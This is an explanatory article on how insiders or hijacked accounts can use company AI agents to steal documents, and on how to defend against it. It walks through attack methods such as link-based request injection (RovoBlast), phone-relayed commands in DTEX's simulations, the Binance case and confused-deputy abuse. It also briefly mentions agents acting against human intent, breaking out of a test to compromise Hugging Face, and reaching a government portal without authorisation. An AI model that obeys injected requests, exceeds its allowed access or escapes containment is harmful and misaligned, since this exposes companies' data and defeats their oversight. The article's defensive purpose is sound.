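# Insiders who use a company's AI agent to steal its documents: how it happens and how to defend against it

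## How an insider can use a company's AI agent to send out documents

A workplace AI agent is a language model connected to a company's files, mail and business systems. Employees give it tasks in ordinary language, and it searches, writes and sends on their behalf. Anyone with a working account at the company can therefore ask the agent to find confidential files and send them to an outside address. Unless the model refuses or a security control blocks the request, the agent will carry it out like any other task.

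Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of a company, and an insider is a person who abuses legitimate access. Insider theft predates AI, and companies defend against it with measures such as file permissions and software that inspects outgoing mail. The people who built these defences mostly assumed that a human would open the files and write the message.

### What a workplace agent is

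A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it gives it tools, which are functions such as searching files, sending mail or uploading a document. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call that names the function and fills in details such as the search words, recipient or attachment. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

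*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority the agent holds. Authority matters most for document theft. Goel locates the risk where an agent has more authority than a task requires and the excess passes through its tools.

Products of this kind are already ordinary office software. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft has made generally available for work accounts, can send mail through Outlook, post in Teams, search the organisation's documents and messages, reorganise folders and run prompts on a schedule, according to Microsoft's documentation. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents workspace agents as a way for teams to automate repeatable work. One person builds the agent, and colleagues run it from ChatGPT or Slack.

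### An example firm

If each of the 2,000 staff at a fictional firm gives the company's agent 20 tasks a day, the agent handles 40,000 tasks a day, or 10 million over a year of 250 working days. The figure of 20 is a round guess, but TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports that Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast also assumed 20 prompts per user per day in a conference talk.

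The firm's agent can search files, send mail, share files and fetch web pages. The last three are outbound channels, or routes the agent can use to move data out of the company. Fetching a page is one because a request to an outside site can carry information to whoever runs it.

One of the 2,000 is an analyst whose account can open 40,000 files. Last year she used 600 of them, or 1.5%. Such a gap usually comes from oversharing, which means that files are open to more employees than need them. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the usual causes, including company-wide sites, public links and group access that nobody has reviewed in years.

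### One request, step by step

Suppose the analyst asks the agent to summarize this year's supplier contracts in a document and email it to her manager. The model receives her request, the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, and a description of the tools. It breaks the request into steps and starts on them.

The agent then runs a search. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, Cowork's search draws on a layer that connects a person's mail, meetings, files and chats with signals such as whom she works with. The agent can therefore find material that the analyst never pointed it to, as long as her permissions allow it. It then reads the contracts, writes the summary, saves the file and drafts the email.

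Cowork typically shows the user a dialog before it sends a message or shares a document, with the full content and buttons to send or cancel. The user can also allow similar actions for the rest of the conversation, after which the dialogs stop. ChatGPT workspace agents have a similar default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, actions that change or send something start on "Always ask", and for some apps this can be switched to "Never ask".

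The approval dialog goes to the person who made the request. This makes sense for catching mistakes, because that person knows whether the recipient is right and whether an attachment belongs there. It doesn't stop an insider who is stealing documents, because the insider can approve the request.

If the analyst instead asks the agent to send the papers on a planned acquisition to an address outside the firm, the agent still searches, reads, attaches and sends, using the same tools in the same order. The analyst's normal work could call for any of these actions, so a defender who looks for a forbidden tool will find none. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov et al., 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent exports data to a temporary file and then emails that file. Each action is harmless alone, but the combination is harmful. DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk software, argues that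 for agents working inside a browser, what the agent did matters more than what the user typed, because one prompt becomes many steps.

### The malicious employee and the hijacked account

Official definitions of insider risk are broad. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the United States' National Insider Threat Task Force, which counts harm done through authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly". This includes an employee who sends a spreadsheet to the wrong client. Deliberate theft is narrower and has two kinds of perpetrator.

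One kind of insider is a malicious employee with a legitimate account, including someone who got the job under a false identity. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes how applicants secretly working for the North Korean government have sought jobs at Western IT and security companies. Their salaries help fund the country's nuclear programme, and the jobs put them in a position to steal data. Because their contracts and accounts are real and they pass every sign-in check, a company's systems cannot distinguish them from other new hires.

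The other is an outsider who has hijacked an employee's account, session or computer. A session is the signed-in state that a browser keeps, so someone who obtains it may not need the password. Goel describes this case for an agent that serves developers across an organisation. The attacker uses a compromised account to have the agent retrieve sensitive material and send it out. The attacker exploits no software flaw, and the agent "faithfully executes requests".

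An employee and an outsider using an employee's account both reach the agent under a valid name. The agent has no obvious way to tell them apart, but the company does. Stronger sign-in checks can keep an outsider out of an account, but they don't stop an employee who signs in properly. An employee often knows which folder is worth taking, while an outsider usually has to find out before somebody notices. The account's owner may be the one to notice, if she comes across a sent message or a task she never wrote. Cowork, for example, keeps a list of each user's recent and scheduled tasks.

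In the example firm, an outsider has hijacked the analyst's account and wants to steal a folder of 12 files about an acquisition. These are 0.03% of the files the account can open. If the analyst worked on the deal, they are among the 600 files she used last year. Otherwise, they are among the 39,400 she could open but never did.

### Who can write or change the request

In the simplest case, the employee types the request to the agent personally. The record correctly shows who made the request and what it said, and only the employee's purpose is improper.

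Someone else can type in the employee's session by using an unlocked laptop, stealing the session or controlling the computer remotely. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork (a different product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), also has a feature called Dispatch that, according to CyberScoop, relays commands from a user's phone to the agent on the desktop, so someone who controls that phone may be able to control the agent.

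Some requests run without anyone typing. Cowork can run a prompt every morning, and other software can start a ChatGPT workspace agent with an access token. A company that recovers a hijacked account should therefore check the account's scheduled tasks and tokens as well as reset the password.

A colleague can also edit the stored instructions of a shared agent. These are the standing directions that the builder writes once and that the agent receives with every user's request. Who may change them depends on the product, and the differences are large:

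- In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, sharing an agent with a named colleague for joint authoring gives that colleague the right to view, edit, configure, share and publish it, though not to delete it, according to Microsoft.
- By late October 2026 Microsoft (2026) had also launched a Viewer role there, which shows a fellow builder only an agent's analytics and evaluations.
- In the simpler agents of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, people who receive a shared agent cannot edit it, and Microsoft leaves all editing rights with the owner.
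- For ChatGPT workspace agents, administrators grant the right to run agents separately from the right to build and publish them, and a version history lets an agent's creator look back at earlier versions.

An edit like this has a wider effect than a single stolen account. insidejob's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, copied from an entry in MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), describes such a change as lasting beyond a single agent and affecting every agent that shares the configuration. It lists the technique as demonstrated in research or controlled settings.

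The editor may not have access to the acquisition folder, but the agent can still open it when a colleague with access runs it, because the agent works with that colleague's permissions. If the agent instead uses one account for everyone, an arrangement known as shared credentials, the editor may not have to wait for that colleague.

A personal agent can also have stored instructions. Cowork loads a user's custom skills, which are small instruction files, from a folder in that user's OneDrive at the start of every conversation. Anyone who can write to that folder can therefore influence what the agent does.

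Finally, a link can fill in the request. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how a prepared link put an attacker's text into the chat of Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant for its own products and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Rovo then ran the text as the signed-in user's own request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* adds that no warning appeared and that nothing marked the session as having started from outside. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed the vulnerability on its own servers on July 8, 2026, so customers had nothing to install. Varonis had found a related weakness in the enterprise search of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which The Next Web described in June.

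The link differs from the other methods in this group because the person who clicks is honest and the attacker never holds an account. But the agent receives the attacker's instructions as the user's own prompt, under her name and with her permissions, so to the agent this is the same as a hijacked session that lasts for one request.

### Prompt injection and agents that misbehave unprompted

Most research on agent security concerns prompt injection rather than theft by insiders. In prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes the limit of the attacker's control: "The adversary controls content, not code." Fortune (2025) reported an example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an attacker could exploit a flaw just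 by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

Besides the link that Varonis found, The Hacker News describes a separate attack on Rovo, by the security company PromptArmor, in which the instructions were inside a file that the assistant processed. Defences that screen files could help against that attack, but they have nothing to examine when the instructions arrive as the user's request, as with the link.

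Definitions of prompt injection vary. Abaev and colleagues use "direct" prompt injection for replacing a legitimate recipient with the attacker's address in the agent's input, and "indirect" for hiding instructions in a document. Here, prompt injection means only the indirect kind.

A third problem is that an agent can leak data without an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of goals it picked up in training. Pistillo and colleagues likewise propose that governments treat the AI model itself as an insider. Simple errors can also cause leaks. In an incident described in TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, a coding assistant repeatedly sent company passwords to an outside AI service while an engineer was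 using it for a routine review. It is therefore worth checking whether a person gave the order in cases that vendors or surveys attribute to "AI insiders".

If a company does not log prompts, it may be unable to tell after a leak whether its agent misbehaved on its own or responded to malicious instructions, according to CyberScoop.

### Why it does not help to trust only the user

One well-regarded approach to prompt injection is to trust the user's request and distrust everything else. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, carries this out strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts:

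1. A planning model receives the trusted user query and writes a plan, as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A separate, quarantined model extracts values from the material that the tools return, such as a date or an address. The interpreter stores these with tags, and nothing in them can send instructions back to the planning model.
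4. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the call, its details and their tags, and answers allow or deny.

This is strong protection against a poisoned email. The email can at worst change a value, and the policy can then refuse to use that value as a recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) cites as an advantage that the checks depend on where data came from, not on spotting known attack phrases.

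The theft in the example firm succeeds even though the same four parts all work as designed. The planning model receives the outsider's words because they come from the analyst's session, and it writes a program that finds the acquisition files and mails them out. The interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model reads 12 genuine business documents that contain no hidden orders. The recipient's address came from the user's own request, which the system treats as the most trusted source, so a policy that lets users write to anyone they name will allow the call.

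Designers trust the user because they set out to solve a different problem, and threat models in this literature often state that assumption openly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memory, treats the user as "fully trusted" and user accounts as secure. It does consider hostile employees and contractors, but only as people who plant misleading material for someone else's agent to pick up. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a product's prompt injection test results about how well it will resist an insider.

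The policy in the fourth step is still useful because it can include rules that bind the user as well, for instance that text from the acquisition folder may go only to people who can already open that folder. Rules like this, which track what data an action uses and where that data may go, are called information-flow control. They can stop a thief because they apply regardless of who makes the request.

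### What the agent adds to ordinary theft

Insiders could always look around, but tedium held many of them back. John quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, as arguing that the designers of permission systems counted on friction to deter overly curious people, and that friction does not slow an agent down. If the outsider in the example firm opened all 40,000 files for 30 seconds each, it would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour working days.

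That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because no thief would work that way. Companies already had keyword search, which might find the folder in a minute if its name contains the word "acquisition". The agent helps most when the name doesn't reveal the contents. Deal papers often carry a code name, and a search by meaning can find a valuation or a draft purchase agreement from its contents, without the code name. This helps the outsider most, because they don't know the firm's habits.

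The agent also reduces the skill an insider needs. Abnormal AI's *The Insider With an AI Accomplice* (2026), another vendor's account, says that an insider no longer has to know where information is stored or how to query it. This matters more with each system a company connects to the agent. When Varonis asked Rovo for a list of the systems it could read, the list included Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and databases. A person would once have had to learn each of these separately. The agent also collects and sends the information, so one request does work that used to take several programs.

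An AI agent usually does not give an insider access to more documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only company data they already have permission to view, so a hijacked account that can reach 40,000 files can reach the same files with or without the agent. Shared credentials are the exception. Goel points out that when an agent runs under a company-wide identity, users may be able to get files through it that they could not open themselves.

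The agent also adds little for a malicious employee who already knows where the documents are. Opening the folder and attaching 12 files to a message takes a few minutes by hand, so a firm that restricts its agent but leaves ordinary email open won't stop this thief. Using the agent may even be riskier for the thief, because a company that keeps prompts will have the request in the thief's own words.

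That request is hard to find. The outsider may need only one task on a day when the firm's agent handles 40,000, and it will be recorded under the name of an analyst who regularly asks the agent to find and mail files.

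## What cases, tests and surveys show so far

Most public evidence on this kind of theft is indirect. The closest thing to a test is a set of simulations that DTEX described in June 2026, in which an agent carried out parts of a document theft on command. In the best-known real case, the October 2026 robbery of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers used one of the exchange's own AI tools but took money rather than documents.

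### Two simulated thefts with a desktop agent

DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* is an advisory for security teams about Anthropic's desktop agent, which runs on the employee's computer and works with the files, applications and signed-in websites on it. The researchers sent the agent commands from a phone through its Dispatch feature. According to CyberScoop, they used simple, single-turn prompts and didn't have to coax the agent over several messages.

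In one simulation the agent moved information out of Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer and sales records, and into an email:

1. Dispatch passed the command from the phone to Cowork on the desktop.
2. Cowork opened Salesforce through its plugin for the Chrome browser.
3. The plugin put the request to Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI feature. Agentforce summarised the "at-risk opportunities", meaning sales that the company might lose, and copied the summary to the clipboard.
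4. Cowork opened Outlook, created a draft and pasted the summary into it.

The run took 24 minutes. The plugin worked inside the Salesforce session the user had already opened, so it did not have to pass a sign-in check, which DTEX says is often the biggest hurdle for automation. Strong sign-in checks therefore do little to protect customer records once an outsider controls a signed-in computer.

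The run also passed through products from three suppliers, and each had only an ordinary event to record. Salesforce would show a signed-in user asking for a summary, and Outlook would show a user writing a draft. Only someone who could combine the two records would see that customer data was being moved into an email.

In the other simulation, the agent packed selected files into an archive and sent it through the Cowork app to Anthropic's servers. This took 10 minutes, probably because the researchers had left out the browser plugin. The servers are outside the company, but Cowork also sends its normal traffic there, so a company cannot block them and keep using the product. DTEX does not describe anyone retrieving the archive from the servers.

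### What the simulations left untested

The Salesforce run ended with an unsent draft. DTEX explains that it did not aim to complete a whole theft because it already knew that some steps, such as sending a draft, were possible. That is a fair reason not to test whether the agent can send, but the run also did not test several controls that act only when a message is sent. These include an approval dialog, a list of permitted recipients and software that inspects outgoing mail.

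The researchers also chose the files for the archive, so DTEX's two runs don't measure how well an agent finds the files to steal. In the example firm, the outsider would first have to find the 12 acquisition files.

The DTEX runs also show little about whether the model would refuse, because summarizing sales at risk and putting some files in an archive are ordinary office requests that a model has no obvious reason to turn down. DTEX gives one time for each run and no count of attempts or failures, so the runs show that the agent can do these things but not how reliably.

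DTEX writes that agents controlled from a phone can "perform reconnaissance, aggregation, exfiltration, and cover tracks in under half an hour". Neither of the two runs it describes includes searching for valuable material or covering tracks, but the claim may rest on other simulations that DTEX ran and did not describe. Alex Desmond, who leads DTEX's insider-threat research, told CyberScoop that an attack now takes 30 or 10 minutes, depending on the task, down from a couple of hours six months earlier. This is a practitioner's estimate, and the advisory contains no earlier measurement to compare it with.

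Twenty-four minutes is slow, since a salesperson could copy a summary into an email by hand in two or three. But with the agent, nobody has to sit at the computer, so an employee can give the order from a train. The commands also start on a device that the company may not manage, where DTEX's own software could not read them.

DTEX sells monitoring software, and the first two measures it recommends are its own products. That gives readers reason to be more careful with the statements about speed and urgency, but little reason to doubt the runs themselves, which used ordinary features of a product anyone can buy.

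### A problem without a patch

The researchers exploited no software bug or faulty setting, so, as CyberScoop points out, their findings have no entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. This separates them from attacks in which a prepared link supplies the request. Atlassian could fix RovoBlast on its own servers, and SearchLeak, a June 2026 flaw in which a link supplied the query to Microsoft 365 Copilot's search, also has a fix. In DTEX's simulations, every component worked as its maker intended, so Anthropic, Salesforce and Microsoft have nothing to repair.

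The company still has to decide what the agent may reach and who may use it. According to DTEX, the agent could reach company data in SharePoint, production documents in OneDrive, mail and drafts in Outlook, everything in Salesforce that Agentforce can access, and any file on the computer that the user can open.

Downloaded copies are easy to overlook. Many employees download sensitive files to work on them locally, and Desmond told CyberScoop that a desktop agent then has all of those copies too. If the example firm finds that too many people can open its acquisition folder and restricts access, an agent that searches only the company's cloud storage can no longer find the 12 files for the analyst. But if she downloaded them last spring, an agent running on her laptop can still read them.

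DTEX also suggests asking whether each user needs Claude for daily work and, if so, whether they need Dispatch too. The analyst may well need an agent that reads contracts, but few people need to control one from a phone. Switching Dispatch off for everyone else would disrupt little work and remove one way into their computers.

### The Binance theft

Attackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, on October 29, 2026. The previous record was the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 (The National, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking unit of the North Korean state, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

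Binance published an initial report on November 3. The Block (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) give the sequence of events from it, which involves the computers of three engineers:

- In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets wanted to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who the colleagues were.
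- In September, the attackers posed as executives of a fictitious company and interviewed a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They had this engineer download a coding assignment that contained malware, which gave them access to the work computer.
- On October 20, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more devices. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June, the other to a third engineer on the wallet team. On one of the devices they found permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on the company's servers.
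- On October 29, they worked from the third engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first. They deployed a container and ran a script that launched the theft.

This case involved two AI tools. The coding tool in June was bait, something the engineer wanted to install. The internal tool in October is more relevant here because Binance had provided it for its own staff and the attackers used it from a hijacked computer. That makes the case similar to the one in which an outsider takes over the analyst's account and uses her agent.

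The first engineer's computer was replaced in June, but the attackers came back to the same person four months later through a colleague. They still knew from the first attempt who did what on the wallet team, and changing passwords could not undo that.

### Did the AI tool have a flaw?

In its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance suspected the laptop of one DevOps engineer, a person who runs the systems on which software is deployed. It thought the attacker had used the laptop to get into a service container and submit withdrawals from there. Binance's report four days later added the other engineers and the AI tool to this explanation.

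Press accounts of that report differ on what the tool did. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers took advantage of "a flaw" in it, but the Binance passages it quotes mention only "compromised internal AI tooling". The Block describes the attackers as simply using the tool. The accounts differ less on what the attackers gained. ITPro and The National say they took over the two colleagues' wallets, The Block says devices, and Khaleej Times says systems. "Devices" fits better with what followed, since the attackers found a deployment permission on one of them and launched the theft from another engineer's computer more than a week later.

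None of these reporters describes what the tool was for, what it could do on a colleague's machine or whose permissions it used. Several explanations fit the published facts, and they call for different remedies:

- The tool may have had a software flaw. Repairing it would then close the route.
- It may have worked normally with the hijacked engineer's own permissions. If that engineer was already allowed to run programs on colleagues' computers, the tool only saved the attackers some effort, and the permission itself was the mistake.
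- It may have used shared credentials with wider permissions than the engineer had. The attackers would then have got more from the tool than from the account they had hijacked, and the company would need to change the identity under which the tool works.
- The attackers may have altered something that the tool passes on to other people, such as stored instructions or shared code, which the colleagues' computers then ran. In that case the important control is over who may edit it.

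The word "compromised" suggests a flaw or an alteration, but companies also use it loosely for anything an attacker has touched. According to The National, Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, but it might have done so in any of the four cases.

Defenders can use the case without waiting for the answer. Most workplace agents read files that a hijacked account can usually reach without them. An agent that can install software or run commands on other people's computers adds a further risk, because someone who hijacks one account may use the agent to take over others and reach their files too. If the example firm's IT department gave its support staff such an agent, the outsider would do better to hijack a support technician's account than the analyst's. A company should know which of its agents can install software or run commands on other people's computers, and on whose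 authority.

### How much the AI tool mattered

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI tool new because security experts more often discuss what hackers might do with their own AI. He also lists the infected package manager, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to deploy software, none of which needed a language model. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* summarises the interview.

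Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction. Salsi said a company should keep its assets in separate segments so that an intruder cannot take everything at once. On this view, the AI tool was one way to get from one laptop to the next, and Binance's main mistake was letting the last laptop move billions.

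The dates support Salsi's view. The attackers started in June and stole the money at the end of October. They waited nine days after the AI tool had given them control of the two devices, so the tool's reach mattered but its speed, DTEX's main worry, hardly did. Outsiders can't tell whether the attackers would have reached those devices another way, but after spending four months on one team they would probably have kept trying. The nine days also gave Binance time to prevent the theft, had anyone noticed on October 20 that one engineer's computer was taking control of two others.

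Binance said publicly that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of them using similar methods, according to The Block. If this theft was the only failure, Binance stopped 57 of 58 attacks, or 98%. The 57 may include the June intrusion, which Binance caught, but the attackers still learned from it whom to target next. A count of blocked attacks can therefore overstate how secure a company is.

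Segal also points out that an engineer whose computer was hijacked through a fake recruiter's assignment may delay reporting it, because that would mean admitting to a job search on a work device. Segal urges companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. The same promise would help with document theft, because an employee who finds a task she never wrote in her agent's history may stay quiet if she would have to explain how somebody got into her account.

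### How common insider incidents are

Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports the results of a survey by Trellix, another company that sells security software. Of the 600 chief information security officers surveyed, 95% said an AI agent or other autonomous system had been linked to an insider incident at their company in the past 12 months. Their companies range from the Americas to the Asia-Pacific region and all have more than 1,000 employees, so the example firm, with 2,000 staff, is large enough to have been included.

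The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks because it covers any incident with any link to an AI system, however minor. Of the 600 companies, 587 (98%) reported an insider incident of some kind, so that question cannot separate companies with a serious problem from the rest. Respondents may also have been poorly placed to judge the link to AI, since 63% said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools.

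Across the 587 companies Trellix surveyed, an average of 43% of incidents came from careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users, 29% from deliberate abuse by such users, and 28% from AI or autonomous systems. People therefore caused 72% of incidents, mostly by mistake, even though the survey counted a broad range of events as AI incidents.

These shares add up to 100%, so respondents had to put each incident under a single cause. When an employee has the company's agent collect and send out confidential files, two causes apply, because the employee deliberately abused legitimate access and an AI system was involved. The case of the outsider in the analyst's account fits neither cause very well, because the analyst did nothing wrong and the agent only followed instructions. The figures therefore can't show whether insiders use agents to steal often or almost never.

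If the percentages are averages across companies, as the wording suggests, a company with two incidents counts as much as one with 200. For example, if one company had two careless incidents and another had 200 incidents, half of them deliberate, the average share of deliberate abuse would be 25%, although about half of all the incidents were deliberate. The real percentages may be higher or lower than the shares of all incidents.

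Incident counts also depend on how companies define insider risk. In the survey, 78% of respondents include AI agents and machine identities in their definition. They will record an agent's errors as insider incidents, while the other 22% may record the same errors as software faults. Help Net Security describes two serious incidents involving agents in 2026. In June, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines got unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. In July, AI agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both cases the agents got into an organisation from outside, and no employee, or person posing as one, told the company's own agent to take documents.

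Some of the survey's other answers are more useful to defenders because they concern things security chiefs know first-hand. Although 89% of respondents had increased their focus on insider risk over the past year, 52% still had no insider-risk strategy. Respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours, while DTEX's longer run took 24 minutes. And 68% said their policies did not address AI risks very well, so at many companies an employee who misuses an agent may not be breaking any rule written with agents in mind.

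These numbers can't be used to estimate how likely such a theft is at a particular company, because the published results don't include incident rates per company or per employee and don't list theft through an agent as a separate category.

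## Finding out what an agent can read, where it can send and whose permissions it uses

The published accounts of the Binance theft don't explain whose permissions the company's AI tool used. A company can find this out for its own agents before anything goes wrong by making an inventory of every agent in use, with enough detail to work out what an insider could take through each one.

### What to record about each agent

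For each agent, the defender should write down:

- the owner, a named employee who can change the agent or switch it off
- the users, meaning everyone who can give it a task, as well as any schedule or other software that can start it
- the sources it can read, such as file libraries, mailboxes and customer databases
- its outbound channels, including any that came with a tool the company added for another reason
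- the credentials it uses, tool by tool, because one agent may open files as the user and query a database as its builder

An agent can easily be left off the company's list of agents. Microsoft describes a support team member who builds a help desk agent and connects it to a company database. The builder turns off the sign-in requirement because the agent is only for colleagues. The security team gets no alert, and nobody reviews the agent before it goes live.

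For agents built in Copilot Studio, administrators can start with Microsoft's Power Platform Inventory, which shows each agent's owner and how much people use it. A desktop agent like Claude Cowork won't appear there, so administrators also have to check installed software and the outside apps that employees have connected to their work accounts.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. An insider has no reason to register an agent built for stealing, so a list without the second rule would miss the agents that matter most. The drawback is that a harmless new agent won't work until someone registers it.

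Entries also go out of date. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Companies should therefore review an agent's entry whenever they add a tool to it.

### Pairing sources with outbound channels

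Next, the defender pairs every source the agent can read with every channel it can send through. The example firm's agent can send data by mail, file sharing and web requests. Suppose the defender sorts the agent's sources into four groups and scores each group from 1 to 5 for the damage a leak would do.

The channels get scores from 1 to 3. Email gets 3 because it carries whole files and the firm can't get them back. File sharing gets 2 because the firm can withdraw a link, though not a copy that someone has already downloaded. A web request usually carries only a short piece of text, so it gets 1. Multiplying the scores gives a rough ranking:

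| Source | Email (3) | File sharing (2) | Web request (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition papers (5) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Customer records (4) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Supplier contracts (3) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Staff handbook (1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The defender would start with acquisition papers sent by email, then customer records sent by email, then acquisition papers shared by link. The three pairs involving the handbook can probably stay as they are.

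The scores are guesses, useful only for deciding which of the 12 pairs to look at first, and some will be wrong. For example, one pair scored 5 but should score higher, because the price the firm plans to offer for the other company is a single number that fits easily into a web request.

A source that one agent can read may also pair with a channel that another agent can use. For example, one agent may be able to read the acquisition papers and save files to a team folder, while another can email anything in that folder. Three agents with four sources and three channels each, all different, have 36 pairs if they work separately. If all three can read and write the same folder, every source connects to every channel, which makes 12 × 9 = 108 pairs. The inventory should therefore list a shared folder both as something agents read and as somewhere they write.

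### The lethal trifecta

Many people who know agent security will check for a slightly different set of capabilities, the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent.

The rule is about prompt injection, a term that software developer Simon Willison also coined. An outside attacker has no way to instruct an agent that never reads anything from outside.

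An insider can type instructions into the agent, so access to private data and a way to send it out are enough for theft. Suppose the firm also has a personnel agent that reads staff records and sends email but never opens incoming messages or web pages. It passes Willison's test because it has only two of the three capabilities, but a malicious employee in the personnel department could have it email out the salary list.

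Willison observes that suppliers usually fixed prompt injection flaws by closing the route that let data out, which can also hinder an insider. But an agent can send data to an outsider in many ways, such as calling an outside service, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click.

The person using the agent also sees its answers. Even if the agent has no outbound channel, an outsider in a hijacked session can read a summary of the acquisition on their own screen. It therefore helps to record in the inventory whether people can reach the agent from computers the firm doesn't manage.

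### Three ways to give an agent permissions

The credentials entry determines how many files each user can reach through the agent. Three arrangements are possible, and sets can distinguish them exactly. Let U be the files the user may open, B the files the builder's account may open, and R the files the user can reach through the agent.

With delegated permissions, the analyst signs in and asks for a document. The agent requests it from the file store in her name, and the store checks her permissions as if she had clicked on the file herself:

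R = U

With shared credentials, the agent requests the document with a fixed account, such as the builder's. The store checks that account and never considers who asked:

R = B

The third arrangement gives the agent limits of its own as well. Let C be the files the company has decided this agent may ever touch, and T the files the current task needs. The store, or a gateway in front of it, releases a document only if it is in all three sets:

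R = U ∩ C ∩ T

The sign ∩ means "in both". FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives a typical example of the third arrangement. A purchasing specialist can open several repositories, but an agent summarising documents from one of them needs to read only that one and doesn't need permission to change anything.

Shared credentials are popular because the builder connects the agent once and it then works for everybody, including colleagues without an account in the system it connects to. With delegated permissions, every user needs an account in that system. The third arrangement takes the most work, because somebody has to decide what belongs in C and T for each agent and each kind of task.

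### What a junior employee gains from the builder's credentials

A finance manager at the example firm builds an agent that answers questions about suppliers and shares it with the whole firm. The agent connects to the file store through the manager's own account, which can open 25,000 files, including the 12 in the acquisition folder.

A junior employee in purchasing can open 3,000 files, of which 2,800 are among the 25,000 that the finance manager can open. The junior employee can't open the acquisition folder. But the agent uses the finance manager's account, so when the junior employee asks it about the valuation, the store returns the document. The agent has given the junior employee access to 25,000 − 2,800 = 22,200 additional files.

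With delegated permissions, the store checks the request against the junior's account and denies it, so the gain is zero. If the firm also limits the agent to a supplier library of 4,000 files, of which the junior can open 350, R shrinks to those 350. A task limit could cut R further, for example to the 40 contracts from this year that the junior can open. The acquisition folder now fails two checks because it is outside both the junior's permissions and the library.

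The larger harm is to the firm. Suppose 15 people are allowed to open the acquisition folder. An outsider who wants its contents would normally have to hijack one of those 15 accounts. After the finance manager shares the agent, the outsider can get them by hijacking any of the firm's 2,000 accounts.

The manager could also have given the agent a service account that can open only the supplier library. Users would still share one credential, so each of them could reach all 4,000 files. That is acceptable if every user of the agent should be allowed to read all of those files. The same test is useful for any fixed account found during the inventory.

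### The confused deputy

Security specialists call the finance manager's agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that has more permissions than the person asking and uses them to carry out that person's request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs to see only those of the person asking.

Their guidance also includes a scenario in which a malicious insider uses a confused deputy to destroy evidence instead of leaking files. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and, in the same request, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks the employee's permissions.

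The underlying cause is often ambient authority, the power a program has because of where it runs. Goel lists passwords and keys stored in the agent's environment, network access, and the right to run commands. Every tool the agent uses inherits these, even if the task doesn't require them.

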